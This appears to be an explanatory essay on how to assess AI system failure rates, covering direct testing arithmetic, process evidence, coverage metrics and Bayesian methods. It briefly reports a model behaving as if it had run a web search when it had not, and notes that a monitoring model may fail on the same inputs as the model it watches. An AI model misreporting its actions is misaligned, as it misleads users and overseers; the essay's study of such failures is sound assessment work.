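# Process compliance as a substitute for testing AI systems, and why test coverage and input similarity fail for neural networks

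## Direct tests, development records and stand-in measures

An assessor of an AI system has to decide whether the system fails rarely enough to go into use. The assessor may work for a regulator, an outside testing organisation or the developer. The simplest way to decide is direct testing, which means running the system on tasks or inputs and counting the failures. When the failures that matter are rare and serious, direct testing takes more trials than most assessors can run, so they look for evidence that is easier to get and could replace some of the trials. One candidate is process compliance, the degree to which the developers did what a standard or safety policy prescribes. Two more come from conventional software testing, which measures how much of the program the tests exercised and treats similar inputs as equivalent.

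The assessor also needs to know what level of risk is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and China's sector rules all presuppose that someone can assess a system's risk before deployment, but none sets a number for acceptable risk. Aviation has one, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain its origin in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. That life is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is about one such failure in a billion hours.

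### Failures, failure rates and risk

In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) define terms for conventional software that mostly carry over to AI. They divide a program's operation into runs, each turning a set of inputs into a set of outputs. A failure occurs when the outputs of a run do not meet the requirements. A fault is the defect a programmer would have to correct to stop the failure happening again. For an AI system, a run might be a single reply in a conversation or a coding job that lasts several hours, and the assessor has to decide which before counting anything.

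The failure rate is the probability that the system fails on one randomly chosen use. It depends on which uses are common, so estimating it requires an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Suppose a coding assistant does harm once in a million ordinary requests, but once in a thousand requests that give it access to a live server. If 1% of requests give it that access, the overall failure rate is about 11 in a million. If 10% do, the rate is about 101 in a million, even though the model has not changed. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, make the same point with a kitchen knife, whose chance of failing to cut a vegetable would probably differ between a private household and a commercial kitchen.

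*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The definition covers both a reactor meltdown and a car crash. The level of risk people will tolerate depends on the setting, and the committee notes that it differs for the same aircraft in commercial and military service.

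*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes direct testing on something close to an operational profile. The team, at OpenAI, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate in real use, and checked the forecasts after release. Most were within a factor of two to five, but one was too low by a factor of 21. The team predicted that, in 1.7 replies per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. The team attributed most of that error to differences between the test environment and the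 live one.

The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations, which is still a small sample for rare events. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once is a little under 10%. Most evaluations are far smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual size at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-10-million failure would occur about a hundred times daily.

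Trials also take more work when the system is an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser. One job can involve hundreds of tool calls. The tester has to recreate the files and services those calls use, because an unreleased model running on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Red teaming, the deliberate search for bad behaviour, finds failures much faster. It does not measure how often they occur in use, because the searcher replaces the operational profile with inputs that provoke failure. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues try to estimate a rate while still steering towards severe cases. Their method can estimate the probability of runaway or repetitive output from as few as 200 runs. But that probability applies to an artificial population of prompts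 built from another language model's vocabulary, and they warn against reading it as a rate in deployment.

### Restaurant scores as a surrogate

A surrogate is something easier to measure that an assessor uses in place of the outcome of interest. For example, diners care about food poisoning, but it is rare and hard to trace, so they look at a restaurant's hygiene score instead. The score also largely measures process compliance, since the inspector checks whether staff wash their hands, keep surfaces clean and store chemicals away from food.

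*Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) compared inspection scores, the stand-in measure, with outbreaks of foodborne disease in Tennessee. Forty-nine restaurants that health departments had identified as the source of an outbreak averaged 81.2 out of 100 at their last routine inspection before the outbreak. The average for all 167,574 inspections was 82.2, and the difference was not statistically significant.

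This may be because only 13 of the 44 items on the form were critical to food safety, and none of the 12 violations that inspectors cited most often was among them. Individual inspectors' averages also ranged from 69 to 92, so a restaurant's score probably depended a good deal on who inspected it. However, 49 outbreaks is a small number, and many more surely went unreported. Earlier studies elsewhere had reached conflicting conclusions.

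The prospect of inspection may still prevent illness by making every kitchen cleaner, even though the scores do not pick out the dangerous restaurants. Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024), in *Foodborne Illness Complaint Systems Detect, and Restaurant Inspection Programs Prevent Restaurant-Associated Foodborne…*, found 93% fewer reported outbreaks among local agencies that used letter grades, but about three times as many among agencies that used numerical scores. The analysis included only 70 agencies, so neither figure deserves much weight. Similarly, a safety policy could make every AI developer more careful even if compliance with it did not help an assessor identify which systems fail least.

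In medicine, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) requires a validated surrogate endpoint to have a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit to patients. Hygiene scores have a plausible mechanism, but in Tennessee they lacked the predictive evidence. An equivalent surrogate for AI would need evidence that it predicts failures across the systems the assessor wants to use it for.

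### Neural networks and programs that people write

Most current AI systems, including large language models, are neural networks. A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. For a picture the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels; for text, software first converts words or parts of words into lists of numbers. These pass through layers of small units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and applies a simple fixed function *f* to the total:

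activation = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. One common choice of *f* turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.5 and −0.8 and no constant, inputs of 2 and 1 give a total of 0.2, so the activation is 0.2. Inputs of 2 and 2 give −0.6, so the activation is 0.

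A training program sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. The weights usually start as random numbers. In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer, for instance a street photograph with the label "pedestrian". The program runs the network on the photograph, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this for a great many examples. A language model is first trained on ordinary text, where the right answer is the next word. The finished network can have billions of weights.

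In the software that controls a train's doors, by comparison, one requirement is that the doors stay shut while the train is moving. An engineer writes a rule that releases them only when the speed reads zero, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to the rule and back. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such a review has to establish that the specification captures the requirements, that the code does what the specification states, and that any code without a corresponding requirement is harmless.

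A neural network has no such path. The code that does the multiplying and adding may be flawless, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights. The National Academies committee observes that a learned component has a set of training examples in place of a conventional component's written functional specification. Nessler and colleagues add that slight changes to the training settings or the starting weights can produce a very different network, although overall performance is often about the same. When a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, there is no wrong line of code for a programmer to correct, and it is hard to say what the fault is.

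### Three ways to run fewer tests

An assessor who cannot run enough direct tests can trust the development process, measure how much of the system the tests exercise, or generalise from tested inputs to similar ones. Each approach reduces the number of tests needed only if a particular assumption holds.

Aviation relies on a disciplined development process to meet its one-in-a-billion target. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that supporting that figure by testing alone would take about a billion hours of operation, or around 115,000 years. Certification works because disciplined development gives good reason to believe that the software contains no dangerous faults, so much less testing is needed. This assumes that following the process makes dangerous faults unlikely. There is reason to believe this for flight software, because engineers understand nearly everything about how the critical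 parts behave. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that degree of understanding infeasible for machine learning, and suggest that systems with machine-learning components may not qualify for the reduction in testing.

In a position paper criticising the draft EU AI Act, Nessler and colleagues argue that only a precise definition of where an AI system will operate, and random tests on that domain, separate a trustworthy system from a careless one. They argue that documentation cannot replace those tests, and they think the large effort is inevitable for many applications. Their argument establishes that a good process cannot guarantee good behaviour from a network. It leaves open whether systems from better processes fail less often on average. If they do, measuring the difference could still reduce the number of tests needed.

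Test coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has run, for example the share of its lines. A line that no test has run could contain any mistake, so low coverage is a good reason to keep testing. An assessor who treats high coverage as a reason to stop must assume that running a part of the program gives a fair chance of exposing the faults in it. This assumption can fail even in ordinary software. For example, a line that divides a total by a count works in every test where the count is positive, but fails when the count is zero.

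Line coverage is almost uninformative for neural networks, because a single input typically runs every line of the arithmetic and brings coverage to 100%. In slides for a workshop at the US nuclear regulator, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak of NIST wrote "Structural coverage – not for neural nets". They would instead measure coverage of input combinations and sequences. Other researchers still measure coverage inside the network, by counting neurons whose activation passes some threshold. This requires the further assumption that tests which activate more neurons are also more likely to reveal failures.

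Generalising between similar inputs can be quite safe when a tester can read the program's rules. If a ticket machine charges half price below the age of 16, the same branch of the program handles a nine-year-old and a ten-year-old, so one test can cover both. A neural network has no such branch to read, so the tester has to choose a measure of similarity, such as one based on pixels or word meanings, and assume that the network behaves much the same on inputs which that measure places close together. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a hope that a system that works on the training examples will work on all similar ones. Nessler and colleagues warn that among three or four inputs where a network works properly there may be another where it does not. Musa and Ackerman noted in 1989 that in conventional software, too, one bit out of thousands may separate an input that runs correctly from one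 that fails.

### The National Academies on safety metrics

The National Academies committee lists failure rates, availability, test coverage and requirements traceability as typical safety metrics for software, but concludes that meaningful ones are nearly impossible to develop for a machine-learning model itself. Because the model is opaque, engineers struggle to tell why it did well or badly, or which features of the data were responsible. Its output can degrade sharply when the input changes, and real-world conditions keep changing. It may also fail to detect corner cases, which are unusual combinations of conditions, or conditions outside those it was designed for.

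The best image classifier the committee cites gets 97% of a standard benchmark right, an error rate of 3%, while a common target for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. The two rates differ by a factor of about 30 million, though the comparison is loose because a wrong label on a benchmark photograph is not an accident and aviation counts failures per hour, not per image. The committee does not expect better models alone to close that gap. It wants engineers to surround the model with safeguards, such as radar that still works when the camera's object recognition fails, and it calls for research on metrics for specific tasks and operating scenarios in place of general performance scores.

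The report covers physical systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, but not chatbots, and describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Its doubts about test coverage are based on engineering judgement, and its discussion of metrics cites no experiment that compares a network's coverage with its failures.

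## Calculating how much direct testing a risk claim needs

Suppose an assessor wants evidence that an AI system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. The simplest plan is to run the system on *n* randomly chosen uses and accept it only if it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the system gets through one test with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants a system that fails at rate *p* to have no more than a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

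*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 the exact answer, rounded up, is 2,995 tests.

Engineers call the result of such a test 95% confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that this means software with a failure rate worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test.

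A system that meets the requirement can still fail the test. One that fails once in 2,000 uses, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 tests without a failure. For one that fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance is 74%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed if the plan allows one failure | Cost of the failure-free tests at $168 each |
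| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | $503,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | $5.0 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | $503 million |

Allowing one failure raises the number of tests by about 58%. The system passes with either no failures or one, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and setting that to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 4.74/*p*. The assessor has to choose the plan before testing starts. If an assessor plans on 2,995 clean tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4,742, the system gets two chances to pass. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses would then pass about 7.6% of the time.

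### Running and grading the tests

The $168 in the table is the median cost reported for GPT-6.2 Astra in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The institute was measuring the model's ability to break into simulated company networks, not how often it misbehaves, so the figure only illustrates what one long agent task might cost. The real bill could be higher than the table suggests, because the total depends on the mean, which a few very long runs can pull well above the median.

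Short replies are much cheaper to test. If generating and grading one chatbot reply costs a cent, 3 million of them cost about $30,000. The 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues drew on at OpenAI could support an upper limit of about 2.3 failures per million if none contained a failure. Testing a claim of one failure in a million may therefore be affordable for a chatbot, but testing even a claim of one in 10,000 is expensive for an agent that works for hours.

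Someone also has to decide whether each run was a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, observed that this step often makes a test take much longer than running the software. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the example of a hospital that has plenty of scans but may need a biopsy to find out whether the network's diagnosis was right. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each of 29,956 agent runs, the review takes about 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work for one person.

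A language model can grade for less money, but its mistakes add work. If it misses half of the failures, the assessor needs twice as many tests. If it wrongly flags 1 good run in 1,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms in 29,956 runs, and a person has to check each one before the assessor can report that no run failed.

### Flight software and nuclear shutdown systems

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, give the example of a life-critical system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant flight systems are so expensive. Thousands of copies of an AI model can run at once, so someone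 testing the model is more likely to run out of money than time.

Bloomfield and Rushby's figure for aviation was a billion hours of operation. By the formula above, a billion hours without a failure gives only about 63% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours. Reaching 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure.

Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

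In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found similar diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the common faults first, and fixing the rare ones that remain improves reliability very little. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

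Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how much a clean record should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the system. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run cleanly for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The same formula applies if we count uses instead of hours. A deployed model may handle millions of requests, but one that has passed 29,956 tests has only about a 3% chance of getting through its next million uses without a failure.

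The same analysis shows how much confidence in a system an assessor needs before testing it. If the system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and there is only time to test it for 1,000, the assessor must more or less believe from the start that it meets the requirement. Evidence about the development process is one possible source of that belief.

These targets are extreme, and direct testing looks much better for modest ones. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, he thinks that merely following a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had more modest targets. According to Salako and Zhao, the limit was 1 failure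 in 1,000 demands for the main, software-based part and 1 in 10,000 for a hardwired backup. At 99% confidence instead of 95%, the formula gives about 4,600 tests for the main part and 46,000 for the backup.

### Miles driven by self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a test. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

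That is the best case, and the required mileage grows quickly once deaths occur. Estimating a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count and (1.96/0.2)² is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are safer than human drivers needs 11 billion miles if they are 20% safer and 215 billion if they are 5% safer.

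Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the 20% comparison takes only 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. They also considered their figures optimistic because they had treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

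*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes Strigini's view that RAND's conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. The same discussion included the objection that RAND had assumed a tiny fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is fair, but customers would already have bought most of the cars in a fleet that size. Their miles could support a decision to keep the cars on the road, but would come too late to inform the decision to release them.

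Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. That is nearly RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's announcement doesn't include a count of fatal crashes. Waymo has driven enough miles to compare its injury-causing crashes with those of human drivers, and it reports 82% fewer than human drivers would have had. At its reported pace of 4 million miles a week, driving the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate would take about 42 years.

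### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula treats every test as a fresh random draw, but tests often resemble one another. Salako and Zhao use a simple model in which the system fails at an overall rate *x*, and a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next with probability λ. The probability of passing all *n* tests is then:

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹

If the tests are independent, λ equals *x* and the expression reduces to (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If failures cluster and λ is 0.9, a system that fails on 1 use in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests, rather than the 5% the assessor expected. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the first, so a system that fails slightly more often than 1 use in 10,000 has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

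An AI assessor could easily overestimate the evidence from 30,000 tests built from 300 task templates. If the template mostly determines whether the agent fails, the tests provide little more evidence than 300 independent ones, which is enough to support a failure-rate limit of about 1 in 100.

Salako and Zhao then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's beliefs when the assessor slightly doubts that test outcomes are independent, for instance with a 5% belief that they cluster. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean record may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the tests are too easy or that the grader is missing failures, and more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations. This result is a worst case from a model that links only neighbouring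 tests, so it does not justify ending testing early. It is better to look for the causes of clustering and remove them.

An assessor also can't test several safeguards separately and multiply their failure rates unless the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered three programs that vote on each output, where each program fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give one explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A language model and a second language model that monitors it could well fail on the same inputs for the same reason, so an assessor would have to test the pair together.

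A wrong operational profile causes a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody knew how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Waymo's record has this limitation. Its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), while RAND's death rate covers all American driving. Even with a correct profile, an assessor may have very little evidence about a rare but dangerous kind of use. If 1% of a coding assistant's requests involve a live server, 2,995 random tests will include about 30 of them. Thirty tests without a failure would support an upper limit of only about 1 in 10 on the failure rate for those requests.

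Nessler and colleagues want developers to specify how to draw a random example from the intended use, down to details such as the camera's resolution, clearly enough that independent engineers would understand the description the same way. They also want testers to draw fresh examples after training ends. If an official test set stays fixed, developers have a commercial reason to do well on it, and information about it will eventually get into training.

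Hostile users choose their inputs deliberately rather than at random. If one prompt in a million gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, ordinary users will hardly ever send it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes certifying AI systems by a statistical upper limit on their failure rate, but excludes deliberate attacks from the certificate. An assessor worried about attackers therefore needs a separate estimate of how hard the failures are to find.

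Finally, the test count applies to only one version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini warned that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it could be than the old one. They saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards. The problem is probably worse for AI, because retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. Repeating 29,956 tests after each monthly update, at $168 per test, would cost about $60 million a year.

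### Ways to make direct testing cheaper

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the amount of labelling, which means finding the right answer for each test input. Their method runs the network on a large collection of unlabelled inputs and records the activations in the last layer before the output. It divides each neuron's range of activations into 20 sections. It then picks a small sample whose activations are spread over those sections in nearly the same proportions as in the whole collection, and people label only that sample. A random sample can by chance contain too many easy inputs, and matching the activations makes this less likely.

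The team tried the method on handwritten digits, steering angles for a car and photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. It typically needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, but the reduction shrank as the networks improved. For three digit-reading networks with accuracies of 93.1%, 96.8% and 98.7%, the method needed 59%, 66% and 71% as many labels as random sampling. Even if the reduction stayed at half, 3 million tests would only fall to 1.5 million. An outside assessor would also need access to the network's activations, which a developer may not give.

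A simpler version sorts inputs by how confident the network is and samples more heavily from those it is unsure about. On the digits, this did even better than matching activations, as long as the network had learned from correct labels. When Li and colleagues deliberately swapped some of the training labels, the simpler method needed roughly three to four times as many labels as random sampling. A network that has learned the wrong thing can be confident in its wrong answers, and assessors test partly to find out whether it has learned the wrong thing.

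Nessler and colleagues allow testers to sample critical cases more heavily if they correct for it mathematically. An assessor of the coding assistant could run 2,995 tests on requests involving a live server and, if none failed, put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate for those requests. Because such requests make up about 1% of the total, random sampling would need about 300,000 tests to include that many. Targeted sampling saves many tests when the assessor knows where the dangerous failures are, but it provides no evidence about the other 99% of requests.

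Other methods measure how close each test came to failing and extrapolate to rarer events. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability that each query will produce a given bad behaviour, then project how the highest of these probabilities will grow as the number of queries rises. Their forecasts remained accurate for up to a thousand times more queries than they tested. A test of a few thousand queries could therefore support a forecast for a few million.

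*Bounding the Black Box* relies on a related method called RoMA, which makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tail of the curve gives the probability of a mistake. On small networks of 300 neurons for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA came within 1% of the exact probabilities in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. But the scores do not always follow a bell curve, and the paper gives language models tested on single-character typos as an example.

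Extrapolation is valid only if rare failures follow the same pattern as common ones. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to think that a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates would stay accurate at extremely low ones, and checking this would require the tests that the assessor is trying to avoid. It seems reasonable to extrapolate by a factor that someone has checked on similar systems, and risky to go much further.

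Some tests are too dangerous to run on the real system. In *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*, a white paper for NIST, Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024) suggest running them on a less critical system that resembles it. A robot vacuum cleaner might stand in for a self-driving car in tests of obstacle avoidance. Their process has five phases: assess the risk of the critical system, find a proxy, check that the two are similar, write misuse cases, and test them. To find a proxy, they compare the two systems' operating environments, purposes, behaviour, algorithms and development techniques. They warn that confidence in the results depends on whether the two systems' training data are equivalent, and that equivalence may be impossible to achieve.

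A proxy makes each test cheaper and safer, but it does not reduce the number of tests. An assessor would still need 29,956 runs of the vacuum cleaner without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and would then need a reason to think that the car's rate is no higher. Laplante and colleagues describe the ability to measure similarity as the key to success, and suggest adapting measures from research on moving trained models to new settings. A checklist is far from such a measure. In their own example, the vacuum cleaner and the car get the same entry in every category except social consequences, and both get the highest possible score for risk to humans.

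## Calculating how many tests process evidence could save

Aviation regulators get much of their confidence in aircraft software from evidence about how the developers worked. They accept a standard called DO-178C, which sorts programs into levels by how much harm a failure could do. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that the standard sets 71 objectives for level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. None of these objectives measures the failure rate. Developers meet them by checking the requirements, tracing each one to the code and testing the code. At level A, the tests must also meet a strict coverage criterion called MC/DC.

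Nobody has a rule for turning a number of objectives into a failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) argue in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that software engineering has no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions will keep the failure rate below a given limit. Even an accurate count of the remaining faults would not be enough to determine the failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others.

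### Software that may have no faults

Rushby and colleagues propose that meeting more objectives makes an assessor more confident that the software is fault-free, meaning that it contains no defect that could cause the kind of failure under consideration. If the concern is a crash, a misspelled menu would not count as a fault. Fault-free software never fails in the relevant way, however long it runs.

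Suppose the software is fault-free with probability *q* and, if it does have faults, fails at rate *f*. Its chance of surviving *n* independent uses is:

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

For example, let *q* be 90% and *f* be 1 in 10,000. The chance of survival is 99.0% over 1,000 uses, 93.7% over 10,000 and 90.0% over 100,000. It never drops below 90%, because *q* does not depend on the number of uses. This minimum is valuable in aviation, where aircraft make an enormous number of flights. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights when Rushby and colleagues wrote.

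The floor also applies in new settings, whereas a failure rate applies to one operational profile. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a fault-free program stays fault-free wherever the range of inputs and the required responses are the same.

A high floor is not enough. Strigini and Povyakalo imagine flight software that has a 90% chance of being fault-free but would fail on 1% of flights if it did have faults. They think the 90% could satisfy the rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the life of the aircraft type, but that the other 10% would probably be unacceptable. The developer therefore also needs evidence that *f* is low. Test flights can provide this evidence, which can be far weaker than a demonstration of one failure in a billion hours.

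Each clean use also makes it more likely that the software is fault-free, because faulty software might have failed. With the figures above, 10,000 clean uses would raise the probability from 90% to 96%, and 30,000 would raise it to over 99%. But this calculation requires the value of *f*, which the assessor doesn't know.

Strigini and Povyakalo deal with this by using whichever value of *f* gives the lowest prediction. That value lies between the extremes, because tests would almost certainly have exposed the faults if *f* were close to 1, and the faults would hardly matter if it were close to 0. They prove that no more complicated belief about *f* would give a lower prediction. For example, if a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure of its safety software, an assessor with no prior opinion gives it a 50% chance of another year without one. The chance is at least 83% if the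 assessor can justify a 50% probability that the software is fault-free, and at least 97% if that probability is 90%.

Guessing at a pessimistic value of *f* would be risky, because an assumption that seems harsh can make faults very easy to detect. For example, an assessor might assume that faulty software is equally likely to have any failure rate between 0 and 1, so that it fails half the time on average. If the assessor also gave the software even odds of being fault-free, 99 clean tests would raise that probability to 99%.

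Regulators do not need to predict an aircraft type's whole life on the first day. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if an assessor is 95% confident that software is fault-free, and it runs for some number of hours without failing, the assessor can expect about ten times as many failure-free hours to follow. The worst-case formula gives this at least a 96% chance. If the first year of service will involve about 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing may therefore be enough. In what they call bootstrapping, the record from the first year then supports a larger fleet in the second, and so on.

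A single failure invalidates the argument because it proves that the software has a fault, which reduces *q* to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this realistic. When a supposedly faultless product fails, its operators normally withdraw it until engineers have fixed the fault, shown that the design was not to blame, or shown that the fault rarely causes failures.

### The saving for a target of 1 in 10,000

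An assessor can use the same reasoning to calculate how many tests process evidence could save. Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, and the process evidence justifies 90% confidence that the system is fault-free. The assessor has no view about how often the system would fail if it did have faults.

Conservative Bayesian inference fills that gap with the worst possibility consistent with what the assessor does believe. For this claim, the worst possibility is that a faulty system fails at a rate barely above the limit. It then violates the requirement but is as hard as possible to catch. Writing *p* for the limit, the assessor's confidence after *n* clean tests is:

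0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 7,472 tests without a failure. In terms of odds, the assessor starts at 9 to 1 that the system meets the limit and wants to reach 19 to 1, so the test results must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. A system at the limit would have a 47% chance of passing 7,472 tests, so passing them all multiplies the odds by 1/0.47, which is also about 2.1.

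This saves 22,484 of the 29,956 tests in the classical plan, or about $3.8 million at $168 each. The comparison is only approximate, because only the Bayesian 95% is a posterior probability, meaning the probability that the system meets the limit given both the prior belief and the tests. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 29,443 clean tests to reach a posterior probability of 95%, which happens to be close to the number in the classical plan.

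The saving depends on the process evidence justifying 90% confidence. If it justified only 50%, the assessor should be 68% confident after the 7,472 tests, and if it justified 10%, only 19%. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no tests. An overconfident assessor therefore runs fewer tests and is less likely to discover the mistake.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to RAND's self-driving car example. If an assessor is 90% confident before testing that the cars meet a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, the conservative method needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with RAND's 275 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the method needs 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure, because the assessor starts out expecting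 the cars to miss the goal.

### Evidence for the prior confidence

Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that an expert, if simply asked, could accurately judge how likely the software is to be fault-free. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and may never learn the true failure rates of the best ones.

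A developer's track record is better evidence. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about what share of the systems from a process will be fault-free, then learns that all *k* systems built with it so far were fault-free. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next one is fault-free is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), which reaches 90% after eight systems.

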